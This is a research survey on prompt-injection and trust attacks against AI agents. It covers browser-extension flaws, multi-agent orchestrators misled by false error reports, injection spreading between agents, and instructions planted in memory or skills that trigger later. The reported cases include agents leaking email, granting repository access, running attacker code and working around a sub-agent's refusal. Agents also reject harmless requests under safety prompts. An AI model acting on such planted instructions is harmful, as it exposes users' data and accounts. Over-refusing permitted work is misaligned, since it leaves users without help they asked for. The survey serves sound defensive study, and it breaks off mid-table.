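Koi found that Claude's browser extension accepted prompts from any web address under claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted another company's CAPTCHA, and a flaw in the CAPTCHA let other websites run code at that address. Any site the user visited could therefore send Claude a prompt as though the user had written it. LayerX then found that the extension trusted the claude.ai page without checking whose code was running in it, so another browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could use the page to control Claude.

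Anthropic restricted such requests to nine predefined tasks, so that outside code could no longer choose their wording. In July, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start those tasks by simulating a click. According to The Hacker News (2026), browsers distinguish a person's click from one produced by code, but Claude for Chrome did not check which it had received. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tasks could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, the tasks ran silently.

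TechRadar (2026) reported that Manifold had told Anthropic about the problem on 21 May, but that it was still present in the version released on 7 July. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the earlier fix had restricted which requests could be made but not who could make them.

Constantin groups the forged click with three other attacks on agents published within about ten days, including one on memory, and argues that all four share an underlying flaw. But the forged click used Anthropic's own prompts and didn't need any hostile text to reach the model, so it was not strictly a prompt injection. A model that ignored every injected instruction would still have been vulnerable, because the only false information it received was that the user had asked for the task. The attacker also needed a malicious extension in the user's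 browser, which is harder to arrange than sending an email. Anthropic's extension could have blocked the forged request before it reached the model by checking in ordinary code that a person had clicked.

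## How trust is inherited between agents

In a multi-agent system, agents pass text to one another. An orchestrator agent divides a task among sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools. The sub-agents report back, and the orchestrator decides what to do next. Developers hope that a group of specialists will handle complex tasks better than one agent could. The division can also look like a security measure, because the agent that reads strangers' email doesn't need permission to send anything.

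### From a stranger's email to a colleague's request

Suppose the firm splits its office assistant into four agents. A mail agent reads the inbox, a file agent opens the firm's documents, a sending agent can email anyone, and an orchestrator assigns the work. The user asks for help with the morning's mail, which again includes the stranger's request for a contract.

The mail agent can't open contracts or send messages, so an attacker who controls it completely can do little with it alone. But the attacker might make it report that it can't finish processing the mail until somebody sends a contract to a certain address. The orchestrator's job is to clear such obstacles, so it gets the contract from the file agent and tells the sending agent to email it to that address. The sending agent receives a routine instruction from the orchestrator, with no mention of an outside source. *Beyond Single-Model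 Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a compliance agent takes in an injected instruction and passes a "tainted approval" to the orchestrator.

A message between agents may name the agent that wrote it, but that doesn't establish whose intention it expresses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the missing check, source authorization. For each action, the check identifies the inputs that functioned as instructions and traces each one to its source. The action is a violation if any of those sources is not authenticated. The instruction to email the contract fails this check because it traces back to the stranger. But the agent that sends the email sees only that the request came from the orchestrator, which it has good reason to trust. A digital signature would prove that the orchestrator sent the message, which would make the stranger's request look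 even more legitimate.

The integrity rule would stop the request if every agent passed on the integrity level of the text it had read. That is harder to arrange between agents than inside one application, because different companies may run the agents. Agents also adapt when something fails, so if one refuses a request, an orchestrator may rephrase it or try another agent.

### The same command from three directions

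Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model's response to a harmful command depends on how the command arrives. The command would install software that gives an attacker control of the computer. They built agents that could run terminal commands and told them to work "efficiently and securely".

In the direct test, the agent received the command in its prompt. In the document test, a user asked an innocent question and the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden inside. In the peer test, one agent retrieved the document and called a second agent, which had access to the terminal. The results differ greatly between two versions of the paper:

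| How the command arrived | Earlier version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directly | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| In a retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| From a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% |

These figures are shares of models, not of attempts. The earlier version gives one result per model in each test. In the later version, the researchers tried six prompts on each model and counted the model as vulnerable if any of them worked, so its figures are likely to be higher. The direct test seems to have changed too. In the earlier version, the user asked the agent to check the text for anything malicious and run the command only if it was safe. The later version describes malicious direct prompts with no legitimate task attached.

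The earlier version ranked direct requests as the least effective and peer requests as the most. The later figures don't support that order, because direct requests worked on more models than documents did, and peer requests worked on only one more model than direct requests. Comparing the same prompt across settings is more informative. The most effective of the six prompts worked on all 18 models when it came from a peer, and in 85.2% of tests across the three settings. If each model was tested once per setting, the prompt worked in 46 of 54 tests overall and in 28 of the 36 direct and document tests, or 78%. The peer setting was still the most dangerous, but by a much smaller margin than in the earlier figures.

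In the earlier version, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 resisted the direct and document attacks but obeyed a peer agent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse.

Trust between agents is not the only factor that could explain the peer result, although Lupinacci and colleagues argue that their design isolates it. The second agent also had a different job. Its developer told it in the system prompt that other agents would call it "to complete specific operations", which was in effect an instruction to do what they asked. In the earlier version, it also lacked the explicit request for a safety check that the direct test included.

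The experiment does show that models often carry out a harmful command when their role is to execute other agents' instructions, even if they refuse it elsewhere. This matters in practice because real sub-agents have similar roles. To show that models trust other agents more than people, researchers would have to keep the role, wording and earlier conversation the same, and change only whether the sender was a user or an agent.

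### False progress reports

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three existing open-source frameworks for multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, and changed the default settings as little as possible. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. In each test, a user asked the system to look at a file or web page, and the attack succeeded if the system then ran the attacker's code.

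Agents in these systems exchange data, such as the contents of a file, and metadata, such as a report that a step has failed. The orchestrator relies on the metadata to choose which agent to call next. The researchers wrote hostile pages that looked like metadata and contained a false error report recommending an unsafe next step. The agent that opened the page passed the report on as the result of its own work, and the orchestrator treated it as a problem to solve. The agent thus became a confused deputy, and the orchestrator could not distinguish the agent's own error reports from those written by an attacker.

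In the main web test, the average attack success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and how it organised its agents. The exact averages are uncertain, because simple averages of the published rates for each model would be between about 49% and 77%. Each combination of model and orchestrator had 60 runs, covering three styles of error report and two phrasings of the user's request. Three kinds of injection text from earlier research succeeded in 0% to 1% of tests. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of tests that used a false error report.

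The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered. Its average success rate against AutoGen fell to around 20% when one page contained both the false report and the code, and was about 30% when the report was in an image. MetaGPT ran the code in 45% of the main web tests but only 3% of tests with a local file.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents, but it is still an indirect injection in the broader sense. The near-zero rate for earlier injections therefore doesn't show that these systems resisted injection in general. Those attacks used existing wording, whereas the researchers designed the false reports to exploit how multi-agent systems work.

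Some agents recognised the danger, but the system went ahead anyway. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noticed that the code was malicious and added warnings to it, then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a note that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. Testing whether each agent refuses harmful requests can therefore overstate the safety of the whole system, because an orchestrator may treat a refusal as a failed step and work around it.

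### Spread from one agent to the next

An agent that accepts an injected instruction may pass it to other agents. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun a harmless project, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of them, chosen at random from the five that neither managed the laboratory nor controlled its robot. The attack counted as successful if an agent ordered the robot to carry out a reaction that would cause an explosion.

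This happened in 23.3% of simulations without a defence. The agents usually passed the instruction on in their own words, sometimes with a new justification, so a filter that looked for copies of the original message would miss much of the spread.

The researchers tested two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to every agent's system prompt. The other, called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only resisted, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop the spread. To check whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers sent individual agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

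| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents treat almost anything unusual as suspect. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions, but it accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The vaccines caused no such drop on average, but the passive one did not make GPT-4o mini any safer, and it still caused an explosion in half of its simulations. Each combination of model and defence was tested in only 36 simulations, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

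Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites other work that found a similar trade-off, in which greater trust between agents improved task success but exposed more than the task required.

The first malicious message in the laboratory study was a direct jailbreak, so the study measured how the attack spread after the attacker had already reached an agent. Other experiments began with outside content. Triedman and colleagues describe a simulation by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which self-replicating text spread through a company's email assistants and extracted confidential data. Its success depended on the model and the retrieval settings. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single image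 spread to over a million agents. Peigné and colleagues attribute that work to Gu and colleagues (2024) and call its environment abstract and unrealistic.

If each agent that accepts an instruction sends it to *m* others, and each of them accepts it with probability *q*, a defence against spreading has to keep *mq* below 1. On average, the number of newly affected agents then shrinks at each step, whereas it grows if *mq* is above 1. With four messages per agent, lowering *q* from 30% to 20% reduces *mq* from 1.2 to 0.8, so the spread tends to die out. That would protect most of a large network but help the office assistant much less, because the stranger's request only has to get from the mail agent to the orchestrator and on to the sending agent.

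### Commercial platforms

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni disclosed an attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist, a set of agents that companies use to manage records such as IT support tickets. ServiceNow's default settings put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them recruit each other.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, tested ServiceNow's agents with its protection against prompt injection turned on. He created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's, and hid an instruction in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful agent, which copied text from a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out of the company and to give a user administrator rights.

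The attack worked because the agents had the permissions of the administrator who started the task, even while following an instruction from a user with far fewer. If the second agent had used the ticket author's permissions for that instruction, it could not have accessed the confidential ticket. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug and told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

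Customers can reduce the risk by requiring approval for powerful tools and by keeping agents with different duties in separate teams. AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its account shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

Agents from different companies can also work together through the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard. Unit 42 used it to connect a financial assistant to a malicious research assistant. When the financial assistant asked for market news, the research assistant sent it a series of extra questions and instructions before answering. In one demonstration, the financial assistant revealed its system instructions and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it bought ten shares without the user's consent. A typical chat application would have shown the user only the news summary.

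Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol itself and had not seen criminals use the attack. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. It recommends that agents prove their identity with signed descriptions, but notes that this can't stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent.

### Newer models

The TrustFork benchmark is the closest thing to a re-test on newer models. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used it in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* to test eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each orchestrator could consult four sub-agents. Three served the user, and the researchers gave the fourth a risky private goal, such as following an attack hidden in a web page.

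When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 48.6% in one agent program and 55.4% in another. However, the researchers list only 760 of 27,826 valid runs (under 3%) in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. The orchestrator often received no contradicting evidence, including in 48.8% of tasks where it consulted all four sub-agents.

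When all four sub-agents replied and a contradiction arrived, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. The system almost never undid the harm once a dangerous action was complete.

Mao and colleagues also changed the labels that identified each sub-agent's model to the orchestrator. Orchestrators tended to give more work to sub-agents from their own model family. When the researchers reversed the family labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky advice rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which that advice governed the system's action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's detailed examples, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

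In tests with one orchestrator model, Minimax M3, proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three agent programs, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. A verified identity gave the orchestrator more reason to trust a sub-agent but didn't make the sub-agent's advice safer. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm score still rose slightly in two of the three programs.

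### Do agents trust their peers?

Some evidence suggests that models give other agents special weight. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models rely too much on their peers' opinions, even when these contradict the models' own knowledge, and make little use of a peer's track record. Mao and colleagues' results with labels also suggest that how a model identifies the speaker can affect its behavior.

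Agents are also too obedient when no other agent is involved. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private email. The agents complied with most of these requests, in one case disclosing 124 email records, and refused only when a request looked openly suspicious. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that all ten model services tested acted on a casual request that appeared in an agent's memory. The request came with a reason but no claim of authority.

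Where an instruction appears can also affect whether an agent follows it. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested identical instructions in different parts of an agent's working environment. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often when they were in a software project's documentation as when they were in its code or data files. The pattern varied between agents, but it suggests that a model is more likely to follow an instruction in a place where instructions usually appear. When attacks failed, the agents had usually ignored the instruction without explicitly rejecting it, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model identified who wrote it.

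Agents have no reliable way to tell who has authority, and this explains more of these results than a special trust in peers does. A sub-agent expects instructions from its orchestrator, and the third party's request reaches it in the same form. Peer status may add to the effect, but no experiment described here cleanly separates its influence from that of the sub-agent's role.

The answer affects which remedy makes sense. The sending agent needs the request's provenance and a record of what the user authorised, both kept outside the message text. If the problem were only that models trusted peers too much, developers could train them to treat an agent's request as cautiously as a user's. But the sending agent still could not tell whether a particular request came from the user or the stranger, and general suspicion has serious drawbacks, as the laboratory agents showed.

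## How delayed activation differs from immediate injection

In delayed activation, the office assistant only saves a note when it reads the stranger's email. Nine days later, when the user asks it to send a contract to a client, it sends a contract to the stranger.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines delayed activation and compares it with immediate injection on seven models. Attacks that took effect during a later request succeeded much more often, although the delay itself may not be the main reason.

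### The formal definition

Li and colleagues divide an agent's work into interactions, each of which starts with a user's request and ends when the agent has dealt with it. For interaction *t*, *x*(*t*) is the request, *s*(*t*) is the persistent state the agent starts with, and *g*(*t*) is the sequence of actions it takes and results it gets back. The history *h*(*t*) contains all three. When the interaction ends, the application updates its state:

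*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *h*(*t*))

The function *f* stands for everything the application does to save information, such as adding to the conversation history, writing to memory or editing a skill. In the example, *x*(*t*) is the request for a summary, *g*(*t*) includes opening the stranger's email, and *s*(*t*+1) contains the new note.

Another function, *U*, equals 1 if the attacker achieves the goal during an interaction and 0 if not. In a delayed attack, the planting interaction has

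*U*(*h*(*t*)) = 0

and a later one, *k* interactions afterwards, has

*U*(*h*(*t*+*k*)) = 1

No contract leaves the firm on the morning of the summary, so *U* is 0. *U* becomes 1 when the assistant sends the stranger a copy. *k* counts interactions rather than days, so if the user makes 30 other requests before asking for the contract, *k* is 31. The note must also still be in *s*(*t*+*k*) and influence what the agent does. Otherwise, an unrelated mistake that sent the contract to the stranger would count as an attack.

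This definition excludes an injection that immediately sends one contract and saves a note to send more later, because the attacker has already achieved the goal when the note is planted. The note would still be just as dangerous as one saved without sending a contract first.

Other researchers define delayed activation differently. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, count only attacks that cross from one session into another, whereas Li and colleagues include the next request in the same conversation. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, require that the text takes effect later than it arrives, with no contact from the attacker in between. Their definition covers a scheduled job that runs without a user request while the user is asleep.

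*Bad Memory* (2026) compares the two kinds of injection to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver malicious code to a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the website returns the code in its response to a single request. In the stored form, the website saves the code and delivers it whenever someone opens the affected page. Delayed activation resembles the stored form, with the agent's memory in place of the website's database.

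### What the delay changes

When the user asks the assistant to send the client a contract, the stranger's instruction re-enters the context window from the assistant's own memory. Neither the request nor anything new that the assistant reads contains hostile text, so a filter that checks only incoming mail and web pages cannot catch the instruction at that point. It could have done so only nine days earlier, when the email arrived, but the email contained only a request for a note. A filter that also examines stored text could still find the instruction, but it would have to determine that the note recorded a stranger's instruction and not the user's own preference.

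The user also has no reason to expect trouble, because the later request can be unrelated to the one that brought in the hostile text, as Li and colleagues point out. The result may look normal too. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent had already saved an attacker's rule. On average across four agent set-ups, 55.71% of the later runs used the attacker's value, completed the user's task and showed no irregularity.

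The cause of the harm is hard to trace because the instruction is planted in one run and acted on in another. A log from the day the contract left would show the user's request and a note in memory, but not the email the note came from, which the user may have deleted. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, examine a case in which a research agent produced a false report from a poisoned document. The log pointed to the document store, but not to the function call that had brought the document in. The agent's source code contained 1,895 calls that could have introduced outside content, and the log ruled out only 377 of them. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would take hours.

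Better records make it easier to trace a delayed attack to its point of injection. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that can search old logs for the call that created or changed a suspicious memory entry. In an exploratory test on 45 cross-session attacks, which was not part of the paper's formal evaluation, the tool found the point of injection more than 85% of the time.

### Seven models, three strategies

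Li and colleagues built 474 base cases and made four versions of each, for a total of 1,896. In the direct version, the injection has to work during the request in which the agent reads it. In the other three, the text stays in the conversation history, in memory or in a reusable skill until a later request. The main test uses the shortest possible delay, planting the injection in the first request and triggering it in the second.

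One of the three attack strategies in these cases is a dormant instruction, which tells the agent to do something harmful during a later task, such as sending a stranger a copy of the next contract. Another leaves out details that the attacker doesn't know, so the agent must first get them from the user. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a note in a skill for finding places. When the user later asked about coffee shops, the agent asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator, gave that person access to the repository, and then listed the coffee shops.

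The third strategy corrupts a saved fact instead of planting an instruction for later. The attacker might replace a client's saved email address and wait for the user to say "send it to the address on file". In a simulated online shop, Qwen3.5-Flash deleted the wrong product because the attacker had changed the saved product ID. The user had asked for a deletion, so a check that looked only at the choice of tool would have missed the error.

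The agents had 330 simulated tools, and DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the tools' results. This let the researchers test payments, account takeovers, commands to connected devices and leaks of private data without harming anyone. A program scored each run by checking the agent's tool calls and important values, such as the recipient of an email.

Two people separately audited 100 of the cases. They agreed in 97 on whether the attack had succeeded. They also agreed in 97 on whether the scoring rules were right, and in nine of those both found the rules wrong. An error rate of about 10% is unlikely to explain the large differences below, but it makes differences of a few points less reliable.

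The table gives the mean attack success rate across the seven models.

| Strategy | Direct | Conversation | Memory | Skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that first asks the user for details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The delayed attacks had higher averages than the direct ones in every column. For corrupted facts, this was true of every model and storage location. Li and colleagues report an overall average of 45.6% for that strategy, which includes the direct runs. The delayed runs alone averaged 56%.

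Corrupted facts probably worked best because the agent didn't have to follow a third party's instruction. It only had to use a wrong value while doing what the user had asked. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests, where false facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases and attempts to redirect the agent's actions in 35.5%.

The second strategy depends more on the user. Agents obtained all the details they needed in 50.9% of the delayed runs, and the attack succeeded in 62.4% of those. The simulated user was designed to cooperate and usually supplied whatever the agent requested. A real user who had asked about coffee shops might well refuse to name a private code repository.

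Some models did better against delayed attacks than the averages suggest. GPT-5.4 followed none of the dormant instructions in the conversation, compared with 3.7% of direct attacks, a difference of six cases in 162. However, this result did not extend to memory and skills, where it followed about 35% of dormant instructions. Llama-3.3-70B followed no dormant instructions in skills, compared with 3.1% of direct ones, and Qwen3.5-Flash also did slightly better with skills than with direct attacks.

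Direct tests were also a poor predictor of which model was safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed fewer direct instructions than DeepSeek-R1 (6.2% versus 17.9%) but more of the instructions placed in skills (92.6% versus 57.4%).

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is bad at using its memory. In a separate test of four Qwen3 models, the smallest used a corrupted fact 88% of the time when it was in the conversation, but only 1.3% of the time when it was in memory or a skill. The largest model had the highest average attack success rate for all three strategies. Li and colleagues suggest that the smaller models often failed to save, find or apply stored text.

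### Delay or different wording?

The direct and delayed attacks used different text, so the table does not isolate the effect of the delay. Li and colleagues adapted the direct wording from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark. They developed separate delayed wording for each strategy and storage location, and revised it for up to three rounds against another model, MiniMax-M2. They describe no similar tuning for the direct attack. They kept the development cases out of the final test.

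The dormant instructions are also worded as relaying something the user had already requested, while the direct text is not. Ye and colleagues had found that an injection succeeds far more often when the model attributes it to the user, so this difference alone could explain part of the gap.

The test environment also made the delayed attacks easier. Agents with a memory were instructed to review it at the start of each request and to look there for any detail the user had left out. Many real assistants work this way, but a more selective memory system might never have retrieved the planted note.

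For corrupted facts, the direct and delayed attacks give the agent different tasks. In the online shop, the direct attack had to make the agent delete a product without a request from the user, and Qwen3.5-Flash requested confirmation first. In the delayed attack, the user requested the deletion and the attacker supplied only the wrong ID. A closer comparison would have the agent read the false ID and receive the user's deletion request in the same interaction.

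Small changes to the later request can matter more than the difference between direct and delayed attacks. Li and colleagues tested dormant instructions in conversation with several kinds of trigger, keeping the user's task and the planted instruction the same. With the same delay, the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-Plus was 12% with the usual trigger and 88% when the request also mentioned a deadline.

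*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) found a similar effect in GPT-5.4 after the model had stored an instruction to forward email. The model leaked nothing in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft, but in a small follow-up it leaked the document in all 20 runs when the user asked it to send an email. A leak rate measured with one trigger may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with another.

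Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, found the opposite of Li and colleagues. They tested five models on immediate attacks and on delayed attacks through memory, written for the same 12 families of tasks. Immediate attacks succeeded more often on all five models. For GPT-5.4, 22.9% of immediate attacks succeeded, compared with 8.3% of delayed ones, while the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was under one percentage point. The individual figures are imprecise because there were only about 35 attacks of each kind. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that waiting in memory generally makes an injection more effective.

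Xu and colleagues attribute their result to the extra step in a delayed attack, which has to get the agent to save the text and then to act on it. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage, but in the tests by Li and colleagues the disadvantage was evidently smaller than the advantages of tuned wording, a claim to speak for the user and, for corrupted facts, a user who unknowingly requests the harmful action. Both studies are consistent with the more modest conclusion that a low success rate for direct attacks does not guarantee a low rate for delayed ones.

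### Planting multiplied by triggering

The chance that a delayed attack succeeds is the chance that the agent saves the text, multiplied by the chance that a later request activates it once saved:

P(success) = P(written) × P(triggered | written)

For corrupted facts in memory and skills, agents wrote to the store in 1,427 of 2,100 runs (68.0%). Of those 1,427 runs, 1,044 (73.2%) ended in a successful attack, for an overall success rate of 49.7%.

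Splitting the rate this way shows where attacks fail. In this table, the "triggered once written" rate is the number of successes divided by the number of writes.

| Strategy and store | Written | Triggered once written | Overall success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dormant instruction, memory | 84.1% | 38.5% | 32.4% |
| Dormant instruction, skills | 81.3% | 48.2% | 39.2% |
| Corrupted fact, memory | 70.3% | 57.9% | 40.7% |
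| Corrupted fact, skills | 65.6% | 89.6% | 58.8% |

Agents saved dormant instructions more often than corrupted facts but acted on them less often. They wrote to skills slightly less often than to memory, but attacks through skills were more dangerous because they succeeded more often at the trigger stage. Ranking the four attacks by writes alone would have put them all in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues probably overstate how often the first stage succeeds, because they counted any call to the update tool as a write. The agents had general instructions to save useful information, so some calls may have saved something harmless, or a version of the attacker's text too garbled to work. If so, fewer attacks were planted than reported, and those that were planted were more likely to be triggered.

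Xie and colleagues also measure whether the agent reloads the saved text before acting, as a separate step. Averaged over five models, agents saved the text in 77.4% of cases, reloaded it in 86.3% of those, and acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where they reloaded it. The full attack succeeded 41.9% of the time.

A defence that halves either stage halves the success rate of a single attempt, but the two stages behave differently over time. The attacker plants the text once, while the user may trigger it again and again. If agents save the text with probability *w* and each later request activates it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* requests is

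*w* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*]

As *n* grows, this approaches *w*. With the figures for corrupted facts, it is 49.8% after one request and 63% after two, and its limit is 68.0%. In the long run, a defence that only makes triggering less likely delays the harm without lowering that limit, which requires preventing the write.

### New sessions and longer delays

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash to see whether an attack that had failed could succeed in a later session. They took the cases in which the agent had written to memory or a skill but the attack had failed, opened a new session with an empty conversation, and made another harmless request without planting anything new.

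Clearing the conversation evidently does not prevent delayed attacks if the model's memory is kept. Among cases where Qwen3.5-Plus had written to memory, the share that had succeeded rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for dormant instructions and from 60.7% to 94.3% for corrupted facts. The model had written to memory in 81.3% of the corrupted-fact cases, so the attack eventually succeeded in about 77% of all of them. For Qwen3.5-Flash, the corresponding share for corrupted facts rose from 27.6% to 57.1%.

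These increases are larger than independent attempts would produce. Two independent attempts, each with a 41.0% chance of success, would succeed at least once 65% of the time, well short of 85.6%. The difference is possibly because the first session still contained the web page or email that the note came from, which gave the model some reason to distrust the note, while only the note remained in the new session. The researchers did not test this explanation.

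For skills, however, a second attempt raised Qwen3.5-Plus's rate for dormant instructions only from 27.2% to 28.6% of written cases. Independent attempts would have given 47%, so a model that ignored a planted skill the first time usually ignored it again.

The researchers also lengthened the delay by inserting harmless requests between planting and trigger, but only for corrupted facts and only on Qwen3.5-Plus. At the longest delay, 20 interactions, the success rate had fallen from 62.7% to 40.7% in conversation, from 49.3% to 42.7% in memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills. The larger drop in conversation makes sense because the false fact becomes a smaller part of a growing history, while a memory entry or skill returns in much the same form each time the agent loads it.

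Xu and colleagues likewise found no steady decline when they triggered saved instructions in five separate sessions. However, they repeated the same relevant request each time, and they warn that most of a real user's requests would be unrelated to the planted text. In the office example, a week of calendar questions might not trigger the note about contracts, but the note would still be there.

### A real agent program

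To check that the attacks work outside a simulation, Li and colleagues reproduced them in OpenCode, an existing agent program that can work with files, databases and the web. They added hostile text to a page the agent retrieved, and the agent handled a later request with working tools in an isolated workspace. They tested each model on 150 tasks, 50 for each strategy.

| Strategy | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
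|---|---:|---:|
| Dormant instruction | 46% | 18% |
| Instruction that first asks the user for details | 14% | 26% |
| Corrupted fact | 60% | 74% |
| Overall | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Corrupted facts again succeeded most often. The rates include every task, even those in which the agent never retrieved the page or saved its text, so they measure the whole process from reading the page to causing harm. These tasks had no direct version, so the results can't separate the effect of delay from that of wording.

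### Three defences

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four of the models, with 450 delayed attacks per model. Without a defence, 31.8% of the attacks succeeded. Adding rules to the system prompt, such as to treat stored notes as possibly invalid and to save only what the user clearly wants saved, reduced the success rate to 21.4%. A separate model that read each tool result and attached a warning to unsafe ones reduced it to 19.8%.

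In the best defence, a guard model reviewed tool results and each proposed change to memory or skills, and it could block a change before it took effect. This brought the attack success rate down to 16.4%. The result fits the two-stage arithmetic, since a blocked write cannot be triggered later. But because the guard also reviewed tool results, the test does not show how much of the improvement came from checking writes.

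The added rules cut the attack success rate from 42.4% to 18.0% for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 36.9% to 34.2% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Even with the best defence, Qwen3.5-Plus carried out 22.2% of the attacks. The tests reused the attacks from the undefended runs, so an attacker who adapted to the guard model would probably do better.

Li and colleagues did not measure how often the guard model blocked something the user wanted to keep, so an assistant that refused to save anything would score perfectly on this test despite having no useful memory. They also left out the two Gemini models, which had been the most vulnerable of the seven.

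## Injected instructions that wait within a conversation

An assistant without long-term memory can still carry a third party's instruction from one request to the next, because the application stores the conversation and sends it back to the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, instructions left in a conversation succeeded on average three times as often as direct ones, although GPT-5.4 followed none of them.

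### Why text read once stays influential

A language model keeps nothing between replies. When the user writes again, the application sends the model the earlier conversation with the new message at the end. Let *C*(*t*) be the text the model receives at turn *t*, *r*(*t*) its reply together with any tool results from that turn, and *u*(*t*+1) the user's next message. Then

*C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) + *r*(*t*) + *u*(*t*+1)

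where + means joining one text to the end of another. Each context contains the previous one. If the office assistant opens the stranger's email during the first turn, the email is still part of the model's input ten turns later, even if the user has since moved on to booking a train.

The assistant can make the problem worse by repeating the stranger's instruction in its summary. The conversation then contains the instruction twice, once in a tool result and once in the assistant's reply. Removing the email from the history would leave the copy in the reply, which has no label to show that an outsider wrote it.

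A long conversation eventually fills the context window, and the application then has to drop or summarise older turns. Some applications remove old tool results sooner to save space. The influence of injected text can also weaken as harmless text builds up, an effect Li and colleagues found with corrupted facts.

### Conditions, standing rules and gradual framing

An attacker can write an instruction that takes effect only after the user says something. The stranger's email might tell the assistant to send the contract once the user replies to the assistant's summary. The attacker only needs to know that the user will probably reply, not what the user will work on later.

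An injected instruction can also be phrased as a standing rule for the rest of the session, such as copying a certain address on every message with an attachment. Such a rule can take effect many times, and the user may trigger it with very different requests.

Gradual framing spreads the influence over many turns and may contain no instruction. Several emails might refer in passing to an outside address as the firm's contract archive. When the user later asks the assistant to file a contract, sending it to that address seems routine. A filter that examines each email separately finds little to flag. But the attacker has to get several pieces of text into the same conversation, which is harder than sending one email.

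### A two-stage test

In 2025, Schwarz tested delayed activation within a conversation on three models, with 50 fresh sessions per model. The first message combined a harmless task with text that hid an instruction to look for SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers. The second message asked for code in neutral terms. Schwarz counted the output as harmful if the model then wrote a runnable program to find or read such keys, though nobody ran the programs.

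| Model | Identified the concealed target | Wrote harmful code | Harmful code once identified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
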